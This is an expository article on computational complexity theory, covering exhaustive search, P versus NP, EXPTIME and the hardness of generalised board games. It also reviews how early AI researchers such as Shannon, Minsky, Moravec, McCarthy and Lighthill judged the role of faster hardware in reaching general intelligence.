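# Computational complexity and the limits of brute-force computing power as a route to artificial general intelligence

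## Running time, search spaces and brute force

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. It bears on artificial intelligence because many tasks that seem to call for intelligence, such as planning a delivery route or choosing a chess move, can be solved by listing every possible answer and testing each one. This method, called brute force or exhaustive search, works in principle whenever the list is finite, but the list usually grows so quickly with the size of the task that no machine can finish it in practice. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do or learn the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Whether the growth of the list limits AGI depends on how much intelligence relies on this kind of search and how much of the list a better method can skip.

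Researchers do not agree on a more exact meaning for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general, so speed of adaptation to new tasks would be a better measure. The dispute matters less here because neither standard requires a perfect answer to every puzzle of every size.

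### Problems, algorithms and search spaces

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question with blanks in it, and an instance is the question with the blanks filled in. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, the question is whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. One instance is "(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)". Its three variables can be set in eight ways, two of which make the formula true. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure. *Computers and Intractability* (Garey and Johnson, 1979), the classic textbook on the subject, defines an algorithm as solving a problem only if it produces a correct solution for every instance, so getting most instances right is not enough.

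The search space is the set of all candidates that a method could examine. Each extra variable in a SAT formula doubles it, so n variables give 2^n candidates. Ten variables give about a thousand, and 300 give about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This growth is called combinatorial explosion.

To say how an algorithm's cost grows, one needs a measure of size. Formally it is the length of the instance's description, the number of symbols someone would type to enter it, though for SAT people often just count variables. The convention has consequences. A program can look for a divisor of a whole number x by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on up to x. That takes about x divisions, which seems modest until one notices how short the input is. A number with only 60 binary digits can exceed the age of the universe in seconds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's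 *Computational Complexity Theory* points out. Relative to the length of the input, trial division takes exponential time. (Stopping at the square root of x helps, but it only halves the exponent.)

An algorithm's worst-case running time gives, for each input size n, the largest number of steps the algorithm takes on any input of that size.

### How fast the work grows

The table below compares four growth rates on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second for a year, or about 3 × 10^25 steps. Machines this fast already exist. TOP500, which ranks supercomputers, reports in *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) that the Chinese system LineShine runs at 2.198 × 10^18 arithmetic operations a second and that four other systems also exceed 10^18. The figures overstate what brute force can do, because they allow one step for each candidate and a real test takes many.

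| Steps for size n | Where the rate arises | Largest n in one year | Largest n on a machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^3 | Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the schoolbook method | about 3 × 10^8 | about 3 × 10^9 |
| 2^n | Trying every true-or-false choice for n variables | 84 | 94 |
| n! (1 × 2 × … × n) | Trying every order in which to visit n cities | 25 | 27 |
| 2^(2^n) | Listing every true-or-false function of n variables | 6 | 6 |

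A machine a thousand times faster adds only about ten variables to the second row, because a thousand is roughly 2^10. Going from 6 to 7 in the last row would take a machine about ten trillion times faster.

Garey and Johnson printed a table of the same kind in 1979, for a computer that took a millionth of a second per step. Their 2^n algorithm needed 366 centuries for 60 variables. LineShine could take that many steps in about half a second. But a machine doing 10^18 steps a second would need about 40,000 years for 100 variables, so a trillionfold gain in speed lets the algorithm handle only 40 more variables in roughly the same time.

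A better algorithm can raise the limit more than a faster computer can. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through n cities, and the naive algorithm tries up to n! orders. Richard Bellman showed in 1962 that about 2^n × n^2 steps are enough. His method, dynamic programming, finds and stores the best routes through small sets of cities, then uses them to build the best routes through larger sets. On the table's machine this raises the limit from 25 cities to 72, whereas a thousandfold faster computer running the naive method reaches 27. The figure of 72 ignores memory, which would run out long before the end of the year. Bellman's algorithm is still exponential. Garey and Johnson remarked that most exponential algorithms are "merely variations on exhaustive search", and that polynomial ones generally come from some insight into the structure of the problem.

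### P, NP and EXPTIME

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n^2 or n^3. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Three computer scientists in Kanpur showed only in 2002 that testing whether a number is prime belongs to P, as MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts. P hardly depends on the choice of computer, because ordinary designs can all simulate one another with a polynomial slowdown. Quantum computers may be an exception for some problems, such as factoring.

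NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time, given the right evidence. The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial", and every problem in P is also in NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list of 300 names means looking up 44,850 pairs. But a network of just one million people contains about 10^1185 groups of that size, and no known method of finding such a list is much faster than trying them all.

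EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in at most 2^(n^k) steps, where n is the length of the input and k is fixed. It includes all of NP, because a computer can check every possible piece of evidence in that time. It also includes the problem of deciding whether White can force a win from a given chess position on a board of any size. The evidence for a forced win can be very long, because a winning strategy has to cover every reply Black might make.

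Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, we can use SAT to decide whether three colours are enough for a map on which neighbouring countries must differ. Each country gets three variables, "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue". The formula requires that at least one of the three be true for every country and that no two neighbours share a colour. It has a solution exactly when the map has a colouring, so a fast algorithm for SAT would yield a fast algorithm for map colouring. SAT is therefore at least as hard as map colouring, up to the cost of the translation.

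A problem is NP-complete if it lies in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, and Leonid Levin reached the same result independently. Map colouring with three colours, the yes-or-no version of the travelling salesman problem and thousands of other problems are also NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open, though most theorists expect the answer to be no.

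### What a hardness result covers

A worst-case running time of 2^n means that at least one instance of each size n takes that long, but the others may be easy. The standard example is the simplex method for linear programming, which means finding the best plan under simple constraints (the cheapest animal feed that meets certain nutritional minimums, say). Mathematicians have constructed instances on which the simplex method takes exponential time, yet it runs quickly on the instances that industry produces. Garey and Johnson thought such cases rare, and they knew of no way to predict which exponential algorithms would work well in practice. SAT is now another example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites it as a problem that is hard in general but tractable for many instances of practical interest.

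The label "polynomial" can be a poor guide to whether an algorithm is practical. An algorithm that takes n^1000 steps is polynomial but unusable, while one that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps is exponential but practical for inputs of ordinary size. Theorists still use the worst-case measure, partly because an average means little unless the likely inputs are specified.

Failure to find a fast algorithm for a problem does not prove that none exists. A known algorithm sets an upper bound on the problem's difficulty, but a lower bound requires a proof about every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Theorists have proved that some problems in EXPTIME lie outside P. They have no such proof for the NP-complete problems, only decades of failed attempts to find a fast algorithm.

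Failure to find a faster algorithm is weaker evidence that none exists than it may seem. The 3SUM problem asks whether some three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A standard algorithm takes about n^2 steps, and researchers widely believed that no algorithm could lower the exponent below 2. In autumn 2026 Anthropic found one that takes about n^1.9992 steps. The improvement is tiny and has no practical use, but it refutes the conjecture. William Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) describes this result, along with the refutations of a similar conjecture about shortest paths and of the exponential time hypothesis, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP.

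Such a question has been partly settled for matrix multiplication, the task in the first row of the table. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, later researchers lowered it to about 2.37, and OpenAI reached 2.25 in October 2026, though a lower exponent still seemed possible. In November OpenAI proved that any calculation built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Because of this lower bound, no calculation of this type can have a smaller exponent. The bound does not cover programs that manipulate the individual bits of the numbers, so such a program could still be faster.

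### Heuristics, and two meanings of "brute force"

When exhaustive search takes too long, a program can examine the most promising candidates first, or only those. A heuristic is a rule or estimate that guides the search in this way, sometimes without guaranteeing a correct result. One heuristic for the travelling salesman problem is to go always to the nearest city not yet visited. Garey and Johnson illustrate the problem with four cities, numbered 1 to 4, whose shortest round trip has length 27. The nearest-city rule finds that trip if it starts from city 1, but finds a trip of length 28 if it starts from city 2. For n cities, the rule takes about n^2 steps, compared with n! for brute force, but it does not guarantee the shortest route. Pruning, which means discarding part of a search space without examining it, can preserve such a guarantee. If setting a and b to true already breaks one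 condition of a formula, a SAT program can skip every candidate with those values without missing a solution.

In everyday use "brute force" also means applying a great deal of computing power to a problem. The term is better kept for exhaustive search alone, because large computations often do not search exhaustively. One example is the factoring of a 193-digit number into two 97-digit primes, which occupied 80 processors for five months. It used a number field sieve, an algorithm that combines many relations among smaller numbers instead of running through the candidate divisors. In describing this computation, MIT Technology Review attributes the slowness of such work to "brute force" checking of possibilities one by one. But trying divisors in turn would take around 10^96 divisions, and the table's machine, far more powerful than those 80 processors, manages 3 × 10^25 steps in a year.

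Modern AI is the largest example of heavy computation without exhaustive search. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the computing power of the biggest known AI data centres at the equivalent of 15.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*. Much of this hardware trains neural networks, adjusting their weights, the numbers that determine a network's output, to reduce errors. If each weight could take only two values, a network with 100 weights would have 2^100 possible settings, which the machine in the table would need 40,000 years to check, and current networks have billions of weights. At each step, the training program calculates which small change to all the weights would reduce the error and makes that change. It therefore tries only a tiny fraction of the possible settings and isn't guaranteed to find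 the best one.

The difference can also show in the results. Mathematicians have long asked how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The proof that four are too few relied on a network of 1,581 points, which others later cut to 509. OpenAI's system later ruled out five colours as well, with a proof that contained no such network. It showed that any five-colouring of the plane would imply another colouring of a better-behaved kind, and then that no colouring of that kind exists. When Gasarch heard of the result in October 2026, he assumed that a clever search had found a larger network.

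## What early AI researchers expected of faster computers

In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig blame some of early AI's disappointments on a mistaken belief about hardware. The first programs tried combinations of steps until one worked, which was practical because the test problems were tiny. Before complexity theory, Russell and Norvig write, people widely thought that solving larger problems was "simply a matter of faster hardware and larger memories". If so, the founders of AI overlooked the elementary point that a faster machine can exhaustively search only slightly larger problems.

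Papers and forecasts from the time only partly support the textbook's account. Some researchers expected bigger machines to bring general intelligence. But the best-known founders of AI understood by the 1950s that exhaustive search was hopeless. They relied instead on heuristics, and expected those that worked on small problems to work on large ones too.

### Friedberg's learning machine

One of the textbook's examples is a set of experiments by Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student who spent the summer of 1957 at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to …* (1958), Friedberg thought a machine could translate languages or practise a profession only if people either described the activity exactly enough for the machine to follow or built a machine that needed no exact description. In his experiments, he tried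 to build the second kind of machine.

On an IBM 704, Friedberg simulated a very simple computer, Herman, whose program had 64 instructions of 14 bits each. A routine called the Teacher gave Herman inputs and checked the outputs, while another, the Learner, altered Herman's program. For each position in the program, the Learner kept two candidate instructions, tried many programs built from them, and then chose the instruction "most often associated with a successful result", in the words of Friedberg's abstract. It occasionally introduced a new instruction at random. Herman had 2^896 possible programs, or about 10^270, which was too many to search exhaustively, so the Learner had to rely on each instruction's record of success.

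Friedberg reported "limited success" with Herman. Even on one of the simplest tasks he could think of, Herman failed several hundred thousand times before it first succeeded. A task made of two parts, each as hard as that one, would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computing. In a sequel, *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North compared versions with and without the scoring of instructions and concluded that scoring could help. They also looked at splitting problems into parts.

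Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI, was unconvinced. In "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" (1961), he wrote that the original machine had taken about a thousand times longer than pure chance, and that the improved one was still a little worse than chance. He blamed the difficulty of assigning credit. Instructions in a program work together in groups, so scoring them one at a time gives little information about which to keep.

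Russell and Norvig say that thousands of hours of computer time produced almost no progress, and Minsky's account supports this. It is less clear whether Friedberg expected hardware to solve the problem, since the 1959 paper describes changes to the method made in response to failure. The episode shows how badly a capable researcher could underestimate a search space, which is a different error from believing that a faster machine could search it.

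### Theorem provers and forecasts

Theorem proving is better evidence for the textbook's claim. Logicians had shown that if a statement follows from a set of axioms in first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), a systematic search will eventually find a proof. Paul Gilmore of IBM wrote a program that searched this way. Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam reported in 1960 that it had run for 21 minutes on an IBM 704 without settling a formula that they worked out by hand in 30 minutes with a better procedure. Later programs used a more efficient rule called resolution, which J. A. Robinson published in 1965, but Russell and Norvig note that these programs failed on theorems involving more than a few dozen facts.

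In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), a review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote that the people most involved in this work blamed combinatorial explosion for "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". Some of them seem to have been counting on those advantages.

The best-known forecasts relied on programs that find short cuts as people do, rather than on faster computers. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, the co-author of one of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, points out that Simon also expected machines to handle, in a "visible future", the whole range of problems that the human mind handles. Computers did not beat the chess champion until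 1997. In the published version of the talk, "Heuristic Problem Solving", Simon and Allen Newell wrote that "any large high-speed computer can be programmed to exhibit" intuition, insight and learning, so on their view the computers of the 1950s were already good enough.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, emphasized machine size and cost. In 1962 Good argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which is handicapped by its small brain. Good expected a machine with the potential of a human baby to cost many times more, and one with the potential of the baby Newton only slightly more than that. Good guessed a date of 1978 and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 Good had moved the date to about 1994.

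In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, one of the most famous forecasts from this period. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser lists enough errors in the article to make the denial credible. Among 67 British and American computer scientists who answered a survey in 1972, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50 years.

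### What the founders had already calculated

In 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published an estimate of how long a computer would take to play chess by examining every possible game. A position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves, which makes 1,000^40, or 10^120, possible games. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one game every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the figure is closer to 10^106. A machine a trillion times faster, comparable to today's largest supercomputers, would still need about 10^94 years.

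In chess, searching only three moves ahead for each side involves about 10^9 positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at one microsecond per position. Shannon therefore suggested that a program should judge positions by rough measures, such as the value of the pieces left on the board, and follow only the more forceful lines of play. IBM's work on draughts in the 1950s began from a similar calculation. Exploring every path through a game would involve perhaps 10^40 choices, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per nanosecond.

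Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw made the same point about proofs. Their 1956 program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". In a paper published the following year, they contrasted it with a procedure that lists everything provable from the axioms in one step, then in two steps, and so on until it reaches the desired theorem. They called this the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys at typewriters would eventually reproduce all the books in the British Museum. It finds a proof whenever one exists, but the number of candidates grows so fast with proof length that it is practical only for the shortest proofs.

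The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem. To prove B, it looked for a known result of the form "if A then B" and then tried to prove A. To prove "if A then C", it could use a known result "if A then B" and try to prove "if B then C". It skipped known results that did not resemble the goal. This way, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, but it could miss a proof that the British Museum algorithm would eventually have found.

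In a 1961 survey of the field, Minsky wrote that a programmer who does not know how to solve a problem can have the machine search a large space of attempts, but that "we usually find the resulting process to be enormously inefficient". Most of the paper is about ways to search less, through pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. In the same year, Minsky said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". His optimism depended on better methods of search.

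### Moravec's argument from flight

Hans Moravec, a dissenter, later made the most explicit case for hardware in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). He compared AI with early aviation. Birds had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but inventors struggled for as long as their engines had too little power for their weight. With enough power, Moravec wrote, "a shingle will fly", and designers can improve the wings once they have something in the air. He argued that AI researchers were spending years looking for efficient methods, some of which might not exist, because their machines were too weak to run the obvious ones.

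Moravec, then at Stanford, estimated how far computers fell short of human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so an image can be treated as a million points. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation, such as detecting edges, and the eye handles about ten images a second. By this estimate, the visual system performs 10,000 operations on whole images every second. The PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was about 1.6 million times too slow. Assuming that a computer could skip some of the work, Moravec reduced the figure to 100,000, and thought that a network of many processors could close the gap within a decade.

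Moravec also wrote that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems". "Brute force" here means heavy computation, since the vision estimate assumes a fixed amount of work for each image. For such a task, a computer a million times faster can process a million times as many images in the same time. Moravec did not think that faster computers could overcome the growth of an exponential search. In the same essay he wrote that finding the best way to assemble a set of components usually means examining a number of possibilities exponential in the number of components. He proposed building in stages, as evolution does, and accepting a less efficient result.

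John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, rejected the claim about known solutions as "simply false". In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on a machine a billion times faster, and believed that existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough. Using Moravec's figures of a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, McCarthy calculated that a PDP-10 should be able to process an image fully in about two days, and the newer KL-10 in about nine hours. He argued that if researchers knew a brute-force solution to vision, they could already demonstrate it slowly.

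This objection is hard to answer for known methods. It is weaker against Moravec's other argument, that faster machines help people discover new methods, because a researcher who waits nine hours for each result cannot try many ideas. McCarthy himself conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase.

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised in 1978), Moravec wrote that early AI researchers had widely suspected their machines were too small, but had hoped that clever mathematics and better technology would soon make up the difference. He was too young to have seen those years himself. He thought later researchers stopped raising the matter partly for fear of losing their funding. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that asking for more computing power had gone against "the orthodoxy in AI at the time". McCarthy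 expressed the usual view in 1977, when he told a reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

Moravec's view soon gained some support from chess. In March 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a computer about 20 times as fast as those used by earlier chess programs. Moravec later raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain from 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second. The supercomputer LineShine is about 20,000 times as fast as that. In 2019 Richard Sutton revived a related argument as the "bitter lesson" of AI research.

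### Dreyfus and Bremermann

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that heuristics would be enough. In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" (1965) and the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he distinguished two things that a chess player does. "Counting out" means working through possible moves and replies one by one. "Zeroing in" means noticing which part of the board deserves attention. In one of his examples, a player remarks that an opposing rook is undefended, and only then works through ways of attacking it. A chess program relies entirely on counting out, and a heuristic shortens the list of alternatives it has to consider. Dreyfus argued that people do not start from a list at all, and that programs that do would meet the combinatorial explosion again once they moved beyond small problems.

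The weak point in Dreyfus's critique is his claim that zeroing in differs in kind from computation. People are not aware of going through alternatives when they spot the rook, but their brains might still be doing something that a program could copy. Dreyfus could not rule this out, and his loss to the chess program Mac Hack in 1967 did not help his case with AI researchers. Muehlhauser still considers the critique the most substantive of the early years and guesses that he would have found it persuasive at the time.

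Dreyfus also cited the mathematician Hans Bremermann, who argued from physics that a computer as massive as the Earth could not have processed more than 10^93 bits in the planet's lifetime. Shannon's estimate of 10^120 possible chess games is far larger. Bremermann concluded that speed alone would not overcome the difficulties in theorem proving and pattern recognition. His conclusion holds for programs that must check the possibilities one by one, but the Logic Theorist already avoided doing so.

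### The Lighthill report

Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside AI, spent two months reading and talking to researchers for the Science Research Council, which wanted advice on a growing number of grant applications. Researchers in Edinburgh were also pressing for a DEC-10, an American computer of the kind most of their US colleagues used. Lighthill finished the survey in July 1972, and the Council published it early in 1973. He approved of research on practical automation and on computer models of the brain. He thought the work meant to connect the two, which he described as building general-purpose robots, had failed.

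Lighthill singled out one general cause of disappointment, "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion", meaning the explosive growth in the number of ways to combine the items in a program's store of knowledge. He thought this growth had caused general theorem provers to fail and had limited learning-based speech recognisers to tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Terry Winograd's much-admired program, which conversed in English about toy blocks on a table, needed a large computer and still ran slowly, even though it covered only that subject. Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent its extension to much wider subjects.

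His argument about heuristics, the proposed remedy, was better. He found that programs succeeded only when programmers built in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem. Chess programs had reached the standard of an experienced county club player, but people supplied their judgement of positions and the machine contributed mainly speed. If heuristics are human knowledge in another form, each new subject needs its own, and success in one subject is poor evidence that general intelligence is near.

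In a reply printed with Lighthill's report, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that the work Lighthill dismissed was basic research with its own aim, to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution between Lighthill and McCarthy, Donald Michie of Edinburgh and the psychologist Richard Gregory. McCarthy later wrote that "the combinatorial explosion problem has been recognized in AI from the beginning". The papers of Shannon, Newell and Minsky show that he was right, but they do not refute Lighthill's point that the only known way around the problem relied on human knowledge. Lighthill had not shown that there was no other way, however, and software that learns from recordings now transcribes ordinary speech.

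The Lighthill report led the Science Research Council and much of the British academic establishment to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. Russell and Norvig write that the government ended its support at all but two universities. Lam (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, a review by a former civil servant, considered this effect far greater than the text justified. Most of the people the report influenced had never read it, and committees without a firm view, like juries, tend to follow whoever has one. Lam thought that Lighthill had been right more often than wrong, though too gloomy about machine translation. He also noted that faster hardware had helped information retrieval, where the real progress had come from "brute force" searches of whole texts for key words. Such a search is exhaustive, but its running time grows only in proportion to the amount of text.

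American AI had different troubles. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, traces the 1970s pressure on its funding to the Vietnam War, which made people question defence spending, the source of much of the money. The pressure did not last everywhere, and Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the decade from 1975 "boomtimes".

### What complexity theory added

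Richard Karp proved in 1972 that 21 well-known problems are NP-complete. His proof did not establish whether any of them needs exponential time, although histories of AI often say he proved that many problems do.

AI researchers knew that exhaustive search fails before Karp's work on NP-completeness, because Shannon had shown it for chess with a few lines of arithmetic. Complexity theory showed that the alternatives were limited too, since unless P = NP, no method can be both fast and correct on every instance of an NP-complete problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon did not seek such a method, and their Logic Theorist used heuristics that were not guaranteed to find a solution. They wrongly expected heuristics that worked on small, tidy problems to work soon on large, untidy ones, and they learned otherwise mainly from how the programs performed.

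Russell and Norvig's sentence therefore describes Good fairly well, and probably some of the people who built theorem provers. Moravec is a poor example, because he wrote four years after Karp and knew that exponential searches grow too large for any machine. Shannon, Newell, Simon and Minsky did not hold the belief. McCarthy's view was close to the opposite. He thought the computers of the day were fast enough and the ideas were missing.

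## Problems that need exponential time or worse on any hardware

Karp's proof left open whether any NP-complete problem needs exponential time, but theorists have proved that some harder problems do. For example, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide who wins from every position in chess on an n × n board, provided the rules don't limit the length of a game. To rule out infinitely many possible algorithms at once, theorists define an artificial problem that every fast algorithm gets wrong on at least one input, then show that a natural problem is at least as hard.

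### The time hierarchy theorem

The artificial problems came from Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), two mathematicians at General Electric's research laboratory. *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* measured time by counting the steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It proved that if one time limit grows faster than the square of another, some problems can be solved within the larger limit but not within the smaller one. For an input of length n, some problems can be solved in n^5 steps but not in n^2. This result is called the time hierarchy theorem.

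The proof adapts an argument that Georg Cantor used in 1891 to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose someone lists all programs that output "yes" or "no" and runs each one on the text of every program in the list. The first four rows below show made-up results.

| | Text of program 1 | Text of program 2 | Text of program 3 | Text of program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
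| Program 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| Program 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Program 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| Contrary problem | no | yes | no | yes |

The last row flips each entry on the diagonal, so it differs from row 1 in the first column, from row 2 in the second, and so on. No program on the list produces the answers in the last row, however long the list is.

This proves only that some problems have no algorithm. To get a problem that a computer can solve, but only slowly, we add a time limit. The input is a text of n symbols, made up of a program p followed by any amount of filler. The correct answer is "no" if p outputs "yes" within 2^n steps when run on the whole text, and "yes" otherwise.

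A computer can solve this contrary problem by simulating p for 2^n steps and reversing the result. The simulation is slower than p itself, because the simulator has to look up each of p's instructions, but the total time is still exponential. Suppose a faster program q solved the problem in fewer than 2^n steps on all long inputs. If q were run on its own text, with enough filler added to make the input long, it would finish within the limit. The correct answer would then be the opposite of q's output, by definition, so q fails on this input and no such program exists. This also rules out every polynomial-time program, because 2^n eventually exceeds any polynomial. The contrary problem is therefore in EXPTIME but not in P.

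The argument covers every algorithm at once because it doesn't depend on how q works. Hartmanis and Stearns's version concerned machines that print endless sequences of binary digits. Their device had to print its digits on a schedule while simulating the first machine on a list. It printed zeros until the simulation caught up, then printed the opposite of the simulated machine's digit and moved to the second machine. The square in their theorem arose because a device with a fixed number of tapes had to imitate machines with any number of tapes.

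A closely related problem is to decide whether a given program halts within 2^n steps. Levin (2020), in *Fundamentals of Computing*, credits Grigori Tseitin with proving in 1956 that this also takes exponential time.

### From artificial problems to natural ones

Few people would want to solve the contrary problem for its own sake, but in 1972 Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer at MIT combined the hierarchy theorem with reductions to prove lower bounds for problems that people had already studied. If every problem in EXPTIME reduces to a problem D, then the contrary problem does too, and a polynomial-time algorithm for D would solve the contrary problem in polynomial time. That is impossible, so D lies outside P. When D is itself in EXPTIME, theorists call it EXPTIME-complete. The reduction can weaken the bound by lengthening the input. If it turns an input of n symbols into one of n^2, a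 bound of 2^n becomes 2^(√n), which still outgrows every polynomial.

A reduction of this kind must express an exponentially long computation as a short instance of D. Levin shows how to do this with a game. One player, the claimant, asserts that a certain program halts within 2^n steps, and the other, the doubter, denies it. The program runs on a simple machine whose memory is a row of cells, where each cell's content depends only on what it and its two neighbours contained one step earlier. The claimant begins by asserting that a particular cell signals "halted" at the end of the run. On each turn, the claimant must state what the three relevant cells contained one step earlier, and those contents must produce the asserted one. The doubter then chooses one of the three for the claimant to justify next. Each round goes back one step in time, until the players reach the start of the run and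 can compare the last assertion with the program's input.

If the program halts in time, the claimant wins by always telling the truth. If it does not, the opening assertion is false. Three true contents would have produced a true result, so at least one of the three the claimant gives next must also be false. The doubter picks a false one each round until it can be checked against the actual input, and the claimant loses. Deciding who wins therefore means deciding whether the program halts in time, which takes exponential time. Yet the board holds only a few cells, a position number and a clock, and a clock with n binary digits can count to 2^n.

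Levin then turns this into "linear chess", in which pieces stand in a single row and only the two at the border between the sides can fight. This game also takes exponential time. Levin writes that no algorithm for such games can be much more efficient than searching all possible positions.

The running time still depends heavily on what the search goes through. For a game whose positions are only five bits long, playing every strategy against every other takes 2^320 matches. Labelling the finished positions as won or lost and working backwards from them takes about 2^(3n) steps for n-bit positions, or tens of thousands for the five-bit game. For a game whose positions fill 13 bytes, the backward method needs 2^313 steps.

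### Chess, checkers and Go on growing boards

Theorists apply these ideas to real board games by letting the board grow. Generalised chess has an n × n board and one king per side, with the other pieces increasing in proportion. The problem is to decide whether the player to move can force a win from a given position. According to *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018), Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this problem is EXPTIME-complete, and J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983 and for checkers in 1984.

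The number of possible games does not by itself make chess hard. Fraenkel illustrates this with nim, in which two players take turns removing objects from heaps. Nim games of moderate size offer more moves than chess, but simple arithmetic on the heap sizes gives a winning strategy. Shannon's figure of 10^120 possible games shows that playing chess by searching every game is hopeless, but only a reduction can show that every method is slow as the board grows.

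The difficulty also depends on how the rules prevent games from continuing forever. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) reports the known results, which the table below gives. PSPACE and EXPSPACE are the classes of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial and exponential memory, respectively.

| Rule against endless games | Chess | Checkers | Go |
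|---|---|---|---|
| None | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete (Japanese rules) |
| Draw after a polynomial number of moves without progress | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | no such rule |
| No position may occur twice | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | open (Chinese rules) |

Tournament chess resembles the middle row, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, so the proof of exponential difficulty does not cover the version of chess that people play. Banning repeated positions makes every game finite, but the problem remains at least as hard as before because a player has to consider the game's whole history.

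The effect of such a ban on Go has been an open question since Robson raised it in the 1980s. Bläser and Czerner showed that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete in a variant where the input also contains a compact description of earlier positions.

The positions these reductions produce are strange. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein thought players would struggle to reach theirs from any reasonable start, though Bläser and Czerner's can arise in legal play. Deciding arbitrary n × n checkers positions is EXPTIME-complete, but the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms* lists the outcome from a natural starting position as an open question.

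None of this applies to a board of fixed size. Ordinary chess has a finite number of positions, so a program could store the best move for each one in a table and look it up. The table would be far too large to build, but because it exists in principle, no theorem about growing boards can set a minimum time for the 8 × 8 game. Ordinary checkers is also finite, and Jonathan Schaeffer's team has shown by computer that perfect play from the opening position leads to a draw.

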